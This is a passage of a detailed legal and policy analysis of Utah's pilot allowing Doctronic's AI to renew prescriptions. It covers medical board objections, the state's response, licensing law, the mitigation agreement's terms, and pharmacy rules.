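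The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the Board on June 25. It argued that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe to use alone. It said an evaluation should also look for important problems that the software missed, renewals it wrongly approved or refused, and worse results among underserved patients. The College asked the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe, but it did not ask the state to stop Phase One.

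In a May 13 letter to Boyd, the national consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the Board's call for suspension and also criticized the safeguard the state relies on most. It argued that professionals who review many machine recommendations come under pressure to approve them quickly, and that supervision can turn into rubber-stamping. Phase One's statistics might not show whether this is happening, because a physician's approval counts as agreement with the software whether or not the physician thought carefully about it. Public Citizen therefore wants boards to require records of when clinicians step in, override the software or reject its output.

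The letter proposes five principles. The first, which is central to the dispute, is that every diagnosis, treatment recommendation, and new, renewed or changed prescription should remain attributable to a licensed clinician "who meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances". The other four are substantive oversight, clear disclosure to patients, records good enough for an investigation, and coordination with federal regulators.

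Phase One satisfies the first principle if the review is genuine. Phase Three does not, because no clinician would look at most renewals, although a physician's name would appear on all of them. The office defines attribution more loosely, and under its definition a physician can be accountable for a patient she has never heard of. According to its FAQ, a physician can approve a renewal either by signing it or by writing the protocol that the software follows.

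Public Citizen also argued that an office of technology policy should defer to the Board on medical questions. On July 30, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organizations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to get boards across the country to oppose AI renewal systems until there is further review. The other ten included the National Association of Social Workers and the National Health Law Program.

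Two academics disputed that the pilot will teach the state much. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, told KUER that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data. He argued that Utah could end up with both harmed patients and poor data, and he wanted the state to suspend the program and redesign it. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, called the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). He told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The only publication on the technology at that point was a paper by company scientists about diagnosis, a different task.

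Bressman's objection is hard to answer for the later phases but weaker for Phase One, because physicians approve every renewal while the state collects the data he wanted. Aaron's objection is more damaging, because unreliable data would undercut the office's main reason for holding a trial.

### The state's reply

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, director of the Division of Professional Licensing, answered the Board on April 21 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

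They replied to the charge that no one had consulted doctors by saying that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, a good number of which the state adopted. This answers the demand for medical review, but they did not name the reviewers in the letter or say whether the reviewers thought the pilot should go ahead. The department did not immediately respond when KUER asked.

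On safety, the directors pointed out that a physician reviews every renewal in Phase One. When the physician and the software disagree, someone assesses the risk using an established academic scoring method. Phase Two will begin only after Phase One has been consistently safe. This is a persuasive answer to the call for immediate suspension, because stopping the pilot in April would have halted a service in which doctors were reviewing every renewal. It is a much weaker answer to the Board's medical argument, which was about whether the software should ever decide alone.

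The directors also reminded the Board of the escalation rules and of the ban on starting drugs or altering treatment. They added that in every phase the software must carry out a comprehensive medical assessment that "mirrors human clinical decision-making". The office calls renewals "administrative work" on its pilot page, but here the directors described them as decisions that need a medical assessment, which is close to the Board's view. The ban on altering treatment only partly meets the Board's concern, because the Board wants someone to notice when a dose should change. Software that cannot change a dose still has to recognize that the patient needs a physician.

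Boyd and Steinagel replied to the charge of financial motives that neither the state nor the department has any interest in how a company fares. They did not discuss Doctronic's interest, which is considerable. Its founders report raising $65 million in under a year.

The directors reminded the Board's members that they serve "in an advisory capacity", and the department told KUER that state law had not required it to consult them. The state appears to be right, since the law directs the office to consult the relevant agencies, and the Division, which the Board advises, signed the agreement. In a footnote to their reply, the directors also objected that Utah's open meetings law allows a public body to issue recommendations like those in the letter only from a public meeting.

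The directors refused to suspend the pilot, noting that the office could modify or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the Board to review the pilot's data, including agreement and escalation rates, to comment on future healthcare proposals and to help find specialists to assess them, but did not offer it a vote. In a separate statement to KUER, the department said the Board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions". Doctronic's spokesperson said only that the company was taking part in the process as designed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

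### The working group

The Board dealt with the open-meetings problem on May 21, when members voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it in the record, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The vote made the letter a formal position of the Board. Busse, Steinagel and Boyd were in attendance. Both public members also attended and explained why they had not signed, but the minutes do not record their reasons. Members also voted unanimously for a joint meeting with the Office of AI Policy.

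That meeting took place on June 18. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a representative of the Federation of State Medical Boards told members that the Federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and that it had written no guidance for AI acting autonomously. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the Board, complained that the discussion had skipped whether to do this and started with how. Jonathan Olsen, an osteopathic physician on the Board, recommended that the Board consider a working group.

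The State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a set of slides prepared for the Board, lists the group's proposed tasks, which are to review what each AI system may do and the evidence of its competence, follow problems in later pilots, and make recommendations to the Board. The group was still active in September, since the Utah Medical Licensing Board's *Agenda* (2026) for September 17 includes an update on its work. The office now says that presenting proposals to the group is a regular step before it approves a clinical pilot.

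For new pilots, this largely resolves the Board's complaint about procedure. It came too late for Doctronic's original agreement, and it gives the Board no veto. The group advises the Board, which advises the Division.

### Where the sides part

The rest of the dispute is about law and medicine, and better consultation will not settle it. Board members said in March that the software was practicing without a license, while the office maintains that a physician's license covers every renewal. They disagree about whether a license can cover decisions the physician doesn't make. Pharmacists receive a prescription in the name of someone who may never have dealt with the patient. The office wants to change pharmacists' work as little as possible and gives them a way to reach a Doctronic physician, but it is less clear what pharmacy law requires of them, or what telehealth law requires of a prescriber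 who has not seen the patient.

Federal law is a separate obstacle. Aaron told KUER that the software is a medical device under federal law, which would put it under the Food and Drug Administration's authority. The office says its agreements affect only Utah's rules, and the contract leaves it to Doctronic to obtain any federal permission it needs. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for any.

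On quality of care, the Board and the state disagree about how much a safe renewal requires, and the College of Physicians doubts that agreement rates can show whether the software does enough. On liability, the state relies on the patient's right to sue and the physician's name on the prescription. Public Citizen responds that an injured patient may struggle to get the records needed to find out what happened and who was responsible.

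## Whether the AI is practicing medicine, and under whose license

Utah licenses physicians under its Medical Practice Act (Title 58, chapter 67 of the state code). According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research service, the act defines the practice of medicine to include diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease or condition "by any means or instrumentality", or attempting to do so. The definition covers acts "by an individual", in Utah or elsewhere, for anyone in the state.

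### The definition, applied to a renewal

Prescribing is the part of the definition that fits most clearly. Once a patient's lisinopril prescription has run out, she needs a new authorization to keep taking the drug, and whoever decides to issue it is prescribing for her high blood pressure. The definition has no exception for drugs a patient already takes or for low-risk decisions. Continuing a drug is also treatment in the ordinary sense.

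It is less clear whether the software diagnoses patients. Under the act, diagnosing means examining someone "in any manner" to determine the source, nature, kind or extent of a disease or condition. It includes reaching a conclusion from information that other people supply, without seeing the patient. Doctronic's software asks the patient what condition the drug is for, whether it is working and what symptoms she has. If her answers only confirm her physician's earlier diagnosis, the software determines very little. But lisinopril can cause a dry cough. If a patient taking it reports a new cough and the software decides whether the drug is the cause, it is judging the nature of a symptom.

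The hardest element is "by an individual". In law, an individual is usually a human being, so on a strict reading a program cannot practice medicine. That reading probably gives the phrase too much weight, because legislators seem to have wanted to cover cases such as a physician in Nevada who treats a Utah patient by telephone. The word "instrumentality" also suggests that a human can practice medicine through a machine. On that view the practitioner is someone at Doctronic, perhaps a founder or the physicians who set the software's protocol, but the definition doesn't specify which.

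Even if Doctronic's software cannot practice medicine, the Division of Professional Licensing could rely instead on section 58-1-501 of the Utah Code, *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*. Under that section, "any person" who issues a prescription to someone in Utah without a license or an exemption acts unlawfully. Helping to issue such a prescription is also unlawful. In statutes, "person" normally includes companies, so the section could apply to Doctronic itself.

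The exemptions in the Medical Practice Act don't fit the software either. Utah allows medical assistants to perform certain tasks without a license, but the act defines a medical assistant as an "unlicensed individual", which again suggests a human. The act also exempts work that a professional does under another license, such as a nurse's, but software has no license. Without the mitigation agreement, software that renewed prescriptions on its own would very probably put Doctronic in breach of Utah law. Phase One is different because a physician decides every renewal, and the software's work resembles a draft from her staff.

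### Whether a renewal is only paperwork

The Utah Office of AI Policy has called renewals administrative work, and this view has some basis in how clinics operate. In the proposal that became Schedule B of its agreement, Doctronic wrote that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction, or by going through a standard set of questions. A physician who approves a batch of requests between appointments may well think of it as paperwork.

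But how quickly a physician approves renewals doesn't change who has the authority to approve them. Doctronic wrote in its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy that the job is to "perform the prescription renewal function currently performed by physicians". The company also argued that a routine refill is a "lower risk patient encounter" and should therefore face less regulatory scrutiny. In making that argument, the company concedes that a refill is a medical act. The proposal mentions that Utah had recently extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, which the Legislature did by changing the law.

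Doctronic has another reason to avoid arguing that renewals are administrative. Its executives consider their AI part of the state-regulated practice of medicine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bressman, the Penn professor who called Utah's approach a flawed playbook, attributes the same position to the state. This position helps Doctronic and Utah argue that the state, rather than the FDA, should regulate the software. They can't easily make that argument to the FDA while telling the Medical Licensing Board that renewals are clerical. It is more defensible to say that renewals are a routine part of medicine and that a state may decide who performs them, but Utah would still have to explain whose license covers the work.

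### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's later pilots weaken the administrative argument further. Legion Health's software renews only psychiatric maintenance drugs. Doctronic's formulary already included some of these, such as the antidepressants fluoxetine and escitalopram. No blood test shows whether an antidepressant is working, so whoever renews one has to judge largely from what the patient reports about her mood, which is much of what a psychiatrist does at a follow-up visit.

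August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's because it covers routine refills. August AI had an agreement but had not begun the pilot by October 8, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

Nolla Health's pilot goes much further than renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported on October 5 that Utah had approved the company's software to write first prescriptions for acne, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the software chooses among preapproved treatments based on facial images and structured clinical data. It can prescribe only creams and other topical drugs, and it may not treat severe acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy also excludes minors and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

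When a prescription is renewed, the state can say that a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, but Nolla's software can do both without a clinician having done either first. In its FAQ, the office describes Nolla as authorized to "diagnose and treat" mild acne, and both verbs appear in the Medical Practice Act. A third new pilot, from Expect Fitness, will design exercise and care plans for pelvic floor physical therapy, which extends the program to another licensed profession.

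Nolla's pilot also reduces physician review in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The office's FAQ describes a stricter scheme for such pilots, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and a company can apply to advance only after at least 95% agreement with physicians. The FAQ is general, so Nolla's terms may differ.

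Nolla's work may still be safer than some of Doctronic's. A mistaken prescription for an acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner. The office chooses pilots partly on this basis, and writes that it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. But the licensing law depends on the kind of act someone performs, so it covers diagnosis even when the risk is low.

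According to the office's Doctronic page, "The AI will not issue new prescriptions". That was accurate for the Doctronic contract, but it did not bind the office in later ones. Nine months after the announcement of the Doctronic pilot, Utah had approved software that does issue new prescriptions. Assessments of the program made in January were therefore too narrow if they considered only routine renewals.

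### What the Division agreed not to enforce

Doctronic's legal protection is in Schedule A of its agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy. Section 15(A) permits Doctronic to use its software to authorize renewals for Utah residents and send them to pharmacists licensed in the state.

In section 15(B), the Division agrees not to take enforcement action against those renewals under section 58-1-501(1). That subsection prohibits practicing a licensed profession without a license, knowingly employing someone else to do so, and prescribing without authority. The Division also sets aside a rule in the Utah Administrative Code against practicing through a business that is not properly licensed. Section 15(B) does not mention section 58-67-501, the Medical Practice Act's list of unlawful conduct. The omission probably does not harm Doctronic, because section 58-1-501(1) also covers anything that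 Title 58 defines as unlawful.

Section 15(D) protects the named prescriber. Without it, a careful physician would have good reason to refuse the role. Under section 58-1-501, a professional may not knowingly let someone else use her authority to practice, "except as permitted by law", and a named prescriber does something very close to that in Phases Two and Three. The same section makes it unprofessional to issue or help issue a prescription without first getting enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications, the reasons a patient should not take a drug. Professionals are also strictly liable in the Division's proceedings unless another provision requires otherwise, so good intentions are generally no defense.

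Section 15(D) protects only a clinician who lends her name and has no direct dealings with the patient or another provider. A physician who reviews renewals in Phase One does more than lend her name, so the section probably doesn't protect her. The Division could discipline her for a careless approval, as it could in any clinic.

The risk to the named prescriber's license is less clear in Phase Two. If she also reviews a renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy and misses a dangerous drug interaction, she could argue that reading a file is not dealing with a patient or provider. The Division could answer that she was no longer "solely" the named prescriber. Doctronic could avoid this dispute by assigning the reviews to other physicians, but then the physician whose license was least at risk would be one who never reviewed a case.

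Section 15(D) of the agreement also misnumbers two of the seven sections it lists on unprofessional conduct in professions from nursing to naturopathic medicine. The printed text cites 59-67-502 and 59-70a-503, but Title 59 is Utah's tax code. The correct sections for physicians and physician assistants are 58-67-502 and 58-70a-503, and the links in the agreement lead to those.

The misprint that matters most is in the citation to Utah Code's *Unprofessional conduct* (2026), because the named prescriber is a physician. That section adds grounds for disciplining physicians to the general ones in section 58-1-501, including using another individual's help in ways that depart from recognized professional standards. On a literal reading, the Division has not agreed to set these additional grounds aside. A court would almost certainly treat the misprinted numbers as typing errors, but a physician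 considering the job could reasonably ask the state to correct them.

### The physician's license

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's FAQ, every prescription in its pilots is issued under an overseeing physician's license and national provider number. The office adds that an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession" and that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched".

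That last claim is hard to reconcile with section 15(D). The standards are still law, but the Division has agreed not to apply many of them to a named prescriber for the one thing she does in the pilot. If her license plainly covered renewals she had never seen, she would not need this protection, though Doctronic's lawyers may have wanted it as a precaution.

The strongest argument for the office's view is that a physician can exercise her judgment in advance by writing the protocol the software follows. Physicians already do something similar with standing orders, written instructions that let a nurse give a flu shot without consulting the physician about each patient. But the nurse is also licensed and has to notice when an order doesn't suit a patient, and no second professional does this when software applies the protocol.

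The comparison works better for Nolla than for Doctronic. Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of acne treatments, so a physician who approves the list has approved every possible prescription. Doctronic's protocol covers about 190 drugs, and the software has to assess symptoms, side effects and interactions for each patient. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he envisions software taking over many routine tasks, including ordering and analyzing tests, so that doctors can manage thousands more patients. At that scale, the state could hold the named physician accountable but could not assume that the physician had considered each case.

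### What happens when the agreement ends

Bressman told the Associated Press that, whatever people call it, software now holds what amounts to a medical license. That fairly describes what the software may do, but Utah did not give it a license. A license is legal authority to practice, whereas the agreement combines a temporary permission with the Division's promise not to take enforcement action. The abstract of Michelle Mello's March commentary, on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer.

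Doctronic's position is also much less secure than a physician's. The Division cannot suspend or revoke a physician's license by citation alone, according to the penalties section of the Medical Practice Act on Counsel Stack. Doctronic loses its protection under section 10 as soon as the office gives notice that it is ending the agreement, and the statute gives it no property right to stay in the program.

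After that, Doctronic would again face the ordinary penalties for any renewal the software decided alone. Unlawful conduct is a third-degree felony. The Division can also order a violator to stop and impose a fine of up to $10,000 for a single violation or $2,000 a day for a continuing one, whichever is greater. Doctronic could still have physicians approve each renewal with the software's advice, provided it met the telehealth rules. If the agreement did lapse in October 2026, the lapse may therefore have made little difference to licensing, since the pilot was still in Phase One in August.

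Two parts of the agreement suggest different consequences for a breach. Under section 15(B), the Division's promise holds only "so long as Participant abides by the terms". Read alone, this means that Doctronic could lose its protection by filing one monthly report late. But under section 6(J), if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. If Doctronic can't produce an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void, and the Division may "thereafter" pursue its normal remedies. Doctronic would argue that this more specific process controls, which seems right for a late report. However, the statute also allows the office to remove a company immediately for violating its agreement.

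It is less certain whether renewals made before the breach would remain protected. Section 6(J) describes the agreement as "nullified", which could mean it never had effect, but the word "thereafter" suggests that only later conduct loses its protection.

A named prescriber's protection under section 15(D) depends on an agreement she did not sign, though not on Doctronic's conduct. The notice clause covers only notices between the parties, so she could continue to let renewals go out under her name without knowing that the agreement had ended. She would be wise to require in her own contract that Doctronic tell her immediately if it ends.

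The promise also binds only the agencies that made it. No county attorney signed the agreement, and section 4 preserves the legal remedies of the state and its subdivisions other than the Division. In theory, a prosecutor could charge Doctronic with unlicensed practice during the pilot. The risk is remote because the company could show a jury a state contract under which it "may" do what it did. Neither promise stops an injured patient from suing the named prescriber.

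### Whether Utah could waive the law by contract

All of this assumes that the office and the Division had the power to make the agreement. They relied on section 13-72-302 of the Utah Code, part of the 2024 law, which let the office, together with the relevant agencies, grant "regulatory mitigation". When Doctronic signed, Utah Code's *Definitions* listed modest measures under that term: restitution, time to cure violations, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology.

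A challenger would start with that list. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. The specific items here, such as a reduced fine, soften the consequences of breaking a rule, but none of them permits a business to do what would otherwise be a felony. The challenger could add that Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* kept "all applicable civil and criminal penalties" for companies whose technology violates legal requirements.

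The state has a good reply in the same section, which kept a company subject to all legal and regulatory requirements "not expressly waived or modified" by its agreement. Legislators would have had little reason to include that exception if an agreement could not waive a requirement. The provision covers legal as well as regulatory requirements, which suggests that they had statutes in mind and not only agency rules.

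The Division's promises in sections 15(B) and 15(D) are easier to defend than the permission in section 15(A). Under the Medical Practice Act, the Division "may" punish unlawful or unprofessional conduct, so it already has some choice about which cases to pursue. Announcing in advance that it won't pursue one company is a bold use of that choice, but it doesn't change the statute. Section 15(A) has to rest on the 2024 law, because discretion over punishment doesn't include the power to authorize new kinds of prescriber.

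The Utah Legislature greatly strengthened the office's position in 2026 by amending the law so that an agreement permits a use of AI "despite a law or rule" that might impede it. Nolla's agreement came after that change, so its permission has a much stronger legal basis. The amending bill has no clause applying the new definition to earlier agreements. Doctronic could argue that legislators merely clarified what they had always meant, while an opponent could argue that they added a missing power. If the office granted Doctronic an extension in the autumn, it did so under the new law, and the dispute would matter mainly for prescription renewals before then.

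The bill also created the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the office and an agency clarify how a state law applies to an AI product. Utah could use one to settle whether "by an individual" excludes software.

Critics have so far paid more attention to federal law. Bressman asks whether existing law authorizes the pilot, but he focuses on the FDA's authority and a bill in Congress. Commenting on Nolla, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that state sandboxes can temporarily waive state requirements but not federal ones. Utah's authority to waive state requirements for Nolla is now fairly secure. Based on the law's text alone, Utah probably also had the authority it used for Doctronic, though its authority to promise not to enforce the rules is clearer than its authority to grant permission.

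### Licensing the software itself

Bressman would replace arrangements like this with a license for AI. In his April article, he argues that generative AI resembles a clinician more than a medical device. A device regulator can use a fixed set of CT scans to test a program that reads them. But a single generative model may interpret laboratory results, choose doses and counsel patients, so he thinks regulators should assess it as they assess people, by requiring training and competence tests before it practices and continuing to monitor it afterward.

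Bressman bases his proposal on the reform of American medicine in the early twentieth century. The Flexner Report of 1910 exposed wide differences in the quality of medical schools and led to common standards. States still issue licenses, but they rely on fairly consistent requirements that national bodies oversee. Bressman wants a central authority to do the same for AI. He doesn't think a medical board exam would be enough, because a model can answer test questions very well and still invent facts, agree too readily with a patient or give different answers to similar cases. Regulators would have to measure those faults before the software treated anyone.

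Licensing the AI itself, after it passed an assessment, would address the main weakness of the Doctronic pilot, which is that Utah let the service start and planned to gather most of the evidence afterward. It would also give the software its own legal status, so it would not have to rely on a physician's license. But professional licensing works partly because physicians fear losing their careers. That deterrent doesn't work on software, so the penalties would have to fall on the company. A regulator would also need to decide when an updated model still counts as the one that passed. The continuing surveillance Bressman proposes could handle updates only if it kept pace with them.

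The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants legislatures to pass laws licensing AI medical services. Its health policy director dismissed much of the opposition as economic fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July 2026 that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced such bills, many of them based on Cicero's template. The article did not report that Iowa or Idaho had enacted one.

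A licensing statute would remove the doubt about whether an agency can waive the law by contract, and a company would no longer depend on a promise that the state can withdraw overnight. It wouldn't necessarily require the testing that Bressman wants, since a legislature can set the standard for a license as low as it likes. It also wouldn't settle whether licensed software is a "practitioner licensed by law", the phrase in the federal rule on who may prescribe.

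Some states have instead restricted AI, mostly in mental health. In 2025, Nevada prohibited companies from offering AI programmed to do work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. That wording avoids the problem with "by an individual" in Utah's definition because it depends on what the software does, not on whether software can be a practitioner. The same year, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative tasks. Oregon's restriction concerns only nursing titles. Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI, as Utah has done, so a company's right to let software make a clinical decision increasingly depends on where the patient lives.

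## How pharmacy and telehealth rules apply to an AI renewal

A pharmacist must fill a renewal before the patient can get the medication. Utah's agreement with Doctronic relaxes rules for the company's software and its named prescribers, but the pharmacist works under a separate law, the Pharmacy Practice Act (Title 58, chapter 17b of the state code). From Phase Two on, the pharmacist will usually be the first licensed professional to look at a renewal. Utah wrote its telehealth statute for licensed people, so the agreement has to impose the statute's duties on Doctronic's software by contract.

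### When an AI renewal counts as a prescription

The Pharmacy Practice Act defines a prescription as an order that a licensed practitioner issues in the course of professional practice or under a collaborative agreement with pharmacists. The Utah Code defines a practitioner as an individual whom "the appropriate jurisdiction" has licensed, registered or otherwise authorized to prescribe. Dispensing a drug means interpreting, evaluating and carrying out a practitioner's lawful order. If no practitioner issued the order, the pharmacist has no prescription to fill, and filling the order anyway could also be misbranding under federal law.

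The words "otherwise authorized" might cover a person who prescribes under a mitigation agreement instead of a license. They don't cover the software or Doctronic itself, because a practitioner has to be an individual. An AI renewal is therefore a valid prescription only if it counts as a physician's order. In Phase One it does, because a physician approves every renewal before it goes out. In the later phases, its validity depends on the Office of AI Policy's theory that a physician can approve renewals in advance by writing the protocol the software follows.

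The act also requires an order to include the prescriber's name, address and telephone number, the patient's name and address, the date, the drug and any directions (Utah Code section 58-17b-602). Software can fill in all of these. An electronic order also needs the prescriber's electronic signature, which the act defines as something a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A physician can probably form that intent in advance for a whole category of renewals, but it is hard to argue that she intends to sign a record she doesn't know exists.

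The Utah Administrative Code's *Operating Standards* for electronic prescriptions are harder to satisfy. A pharmacist may dispense on an electronic order only if the prescriber or her designated agent directly supervised its transmission. In Phase Two, the software sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterward, so nobody supervises the transmission in the usual sense. Doctronic could argue that the software is the physician's agent. The rule lets an agent transmit a prescription if the transmission identifies the agent, which the AI label might do. But a companion rule describes an agent who acts on the practitioner's specific instruction, and a protocol for about 190 drugs is very general.

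The relief in sections 15(B) to 15(D) of Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of AI Policy does not extend to the pharmacy rules. The contract cites the Pharmacy Practice Act only to describe the pharmacists to whom Doctronic may send renewals. Section 15(D) protects clinicians whom Doctronic employs or contracts with, so it does not cover the pharmacist at a patient's local drugstore.

The state could reply that permission to send renewals to pharmacists would be pointless if no pharmacist could fill them. The Division of Professional Licensing also enforces the pharmacy rules, and it would struggle to justify disciplining a pharmacist for filling a renewal that it had allowed Doctronic to send. The risk to pharmacists is small. But the agreement keeps in force every law it does not expressly waive, and one more sentence in Schedule A could have removed the doubt. The parties still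 have time to add it if no drug has yet reached Phase Two.

### What the pharmacist can check

A pharmacist must use professional judgment about whether an electronic order is accurate and authentic. If he questions an order, he must authenticate it before filling it, and the prescriber or her agent must confirm it by voice if he asks. He may not fill an order that someone other than its writer has altered unless the prescriber permits the change. These checks protect mainly against forgery and clerical error.

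The pharmacist also has to consider whether the drug suits the patient. This check, which the act calls drug regimen review, involves comparing the order with the patient's record to look for duplicate treatment, harmful interactions, unreasonable doses and signs that she is taking too much or too little. Utah's rule on drug therapy management requires the pharmacist to do this review when dispensing the drug and to resolve any problem he finds, consulting the prescriber if necessary. He must also offer to counsel the patient.

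Suppose a patient's lisinopril renewal arrives a week after another doctor prescribed her triamterene, a diuretic that can also raise potassium. If she fills both at the same pharmacy, the pharmacist will probably see the combination but probably won't see whether she has had a blood test.

Naming a physician as the prescriber makes the first kind of check less informative. A pharmacist who looks up the name will find a real physician, even if the AI made the decision alone. If the pharmacist calls Doctronic, someone there can truthfully confirm that the company sent the renewal. Neither step shows whether a physician considered the patient. This practical problem underlies Quarles's question about the pharmacist's own duty to judge a prescription.

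With an ordinary prescription, a pharmacist could ask the prescriber why she thought the drug was still appropriate. A named prescriber in Phase Three would have to open the patient's file before she could answer, and she might lose her protection under section 15(D) by talking to him. Doctronic's solution is to let the pharmacist escalate the renewal to a different physician, whom it has trained in the program. That physician may be the first human to make an individual medical judgment about the renewal. Schedule B sets no deadline for the physician's answer, even if the patient is at the counter and has run out of pills.

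The AI label should make pharmacists more alert, but Doctronic doesn't have to state on it whether a physician has reviewed the renewal, which is what pharmacists most need to know. Because groups of medications now advance separately, a pharmacist could one day receive a blood pressure renewal that no physician had seen and an eye-drop renewal that a physician had approved, both with the same label.

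The label on the patient's bottle may show even less. State law requires it to include the prescriber's name, but not to mention the use of AI. If the patient photographs that bottle for her next renewal, the picture will show a Doctronic physician as the prescriber, not the doctor who originally chose the drug.

Pharmacists must refuse an electronic order that doesn't meet the rule's conditions, such as one without the prescriber's signature. They may also decline a renewal that they still consider unsafe after speaking to Doctronic, and they could be sued for filling it. The mitigation agreement doesn't oblige them to fill anything, since they are not parties to it.

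It is less clear that a pharmacist could refuse every AI renewal on principle. From Phase Two on, he could argue that no practitioner had issued the order under the act's definitions, but that argument is not available in Phase One.

### Emergency refills as a precedent

Utah already lets pharmacists continue some drugs without the prescriber's approval. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited rule R156-17b-612, which permits an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is using and that the pharmacy has on file. The office described the limit as a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed. It argued that Utah therefore already accepts decisions to continue a drug based on dispensing records, without a full medical record.

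The statute behind the rule, Utah Code's *Emergency refills*, is narrower than that description. It allows a pharmacy to provide an emergency refill only once for any prescription, and only when the prescriber is not promptly available. The pharmacist must judge that the refill is in the interest of the patient's health and may supply no more than the emergency requires. If the prescription is on file at the pharmacy, the pharmacist may supply more than three days' worth only if the prescription expired within the past 30 days or has no refills left.

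Even then, the pharmacist can dispense no more than 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed, whichever is less. A patient who normally collects 90 days of lisinopril can therefore get no more than 30. The pharmacist must then inform the prescriber as soon as practicable.

Doctronic can renew a prescription without an emergency, even if the patient's own physician is available the same day. The renewal can cover 90 days, and the patient can request more renewals until she reaches the program's limit for that drug. Based on quantity alone, the emergency rule supports only Doctronic's shortest renewal, and only the first one. The rule also leaves the decision to a licensed pharmacist, who extends a prescriber's earlier order, whereas Doctronic's software would create a new order by itself from Phase Two on.

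Utah has a more generous rule for insulin. Under section 58-17b-608.2 of the Utah Code, a pharmacist may dispense up to 60 days' supply on an exhausted prescription, once, after trying to contact the prescriber. But Doctronic's formulary excludes injectable drugs, so the software may not renew insulin.

The office conceded that the comparison is "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model. A local pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, has her prescription history and may remember her. A text exchange with an AI does not directly reproduce this. The office also acknowledged that missing information generally matters most in the care of chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

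The emergency rule is a fair but limited precedent, showing that Utah will tolerate some uncertainty to avoid a gap in treatment. It also weakens Doctronic's argument about waiting times, because a 30-day emergency refill would cover the three-week wait that the company's founders cite. However, the refill is available only once, and only if the pharmacist can't promptly reach the prescriber.

The rule for pharmacists who prescribe drugs may be a better comparison. Under the Utah Administrative Code, they must first assess the patient's current health, medical history, allergies, sensitivities, current medicines and reason for treatment, and whether to refer the patient elsewhere. Doctronic's software asks about most of the same things. On paper, its interview is at least as thorough as the one Utah expects of a prescribing pharmacist, but the pharmacist has professional training to help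 interpret the answers.

### What pharmacists and their board have said

Pharmacists could gain from the pilot. In Schedule B, Doctronic describes patients who ask for refills without realizing their prescriptions have expired, so the pharmacist has to contact the doctor's office while other customers wait.

David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, thinks pharmacies may still contact the primary care office for most patients despite the pilot. The patient has to start the Doctronic request, and many patients learn that they have run out of refills only when the pharmacy tells them, he said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). He also hopes pharmacists will have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as the AI, because they know what else a patient takes and can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing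 lisinopril. That argument is persuasive for blood pressure drugs but weaker for antidepressants, where a pharmacist has nothing comparable to measure.

Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the publication's advisory board, thought it would be unwise to let AI authorize renewals at all, especially in mental health. A sudden event in a patient's life may change the dose she needs, and he doubted that an AI could account for that. Doctronic's software could at most escalate such a patient's case.

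Nau had the impression that the Division, which oversees the state's medical and pharmacy boards, had little role in structuring the project. The Division did sign the agreement, and the Office of AI Policy says Utah-licensed experts with medical or pharmacy degrees reviewed the formulary before launch. The Utah State Board of Pharmacy (2026) listed Doctronic for discussion at its February 24 meeting, four months after the signing, and "Office of AI" is on its agenda for July 28.

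According to the May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, members of the pharmacy and medical boards also publicly raised concerns about drugs for irregular heart rhythms, bleeding caused by blood thinners, and the risks of steroids and diuretics when the prescriber has incomplete records. Besides the removal of flecainide, the office proposed safeguards for several other drugs. These comments concern the choice of drugs, whereas Nau wants the boards to write rules on AI prescribing more broadly. Such rules could also settle what a pharmacist should do with a renewal that no physician has reviewed.

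### The telehealth statute, clause by clause

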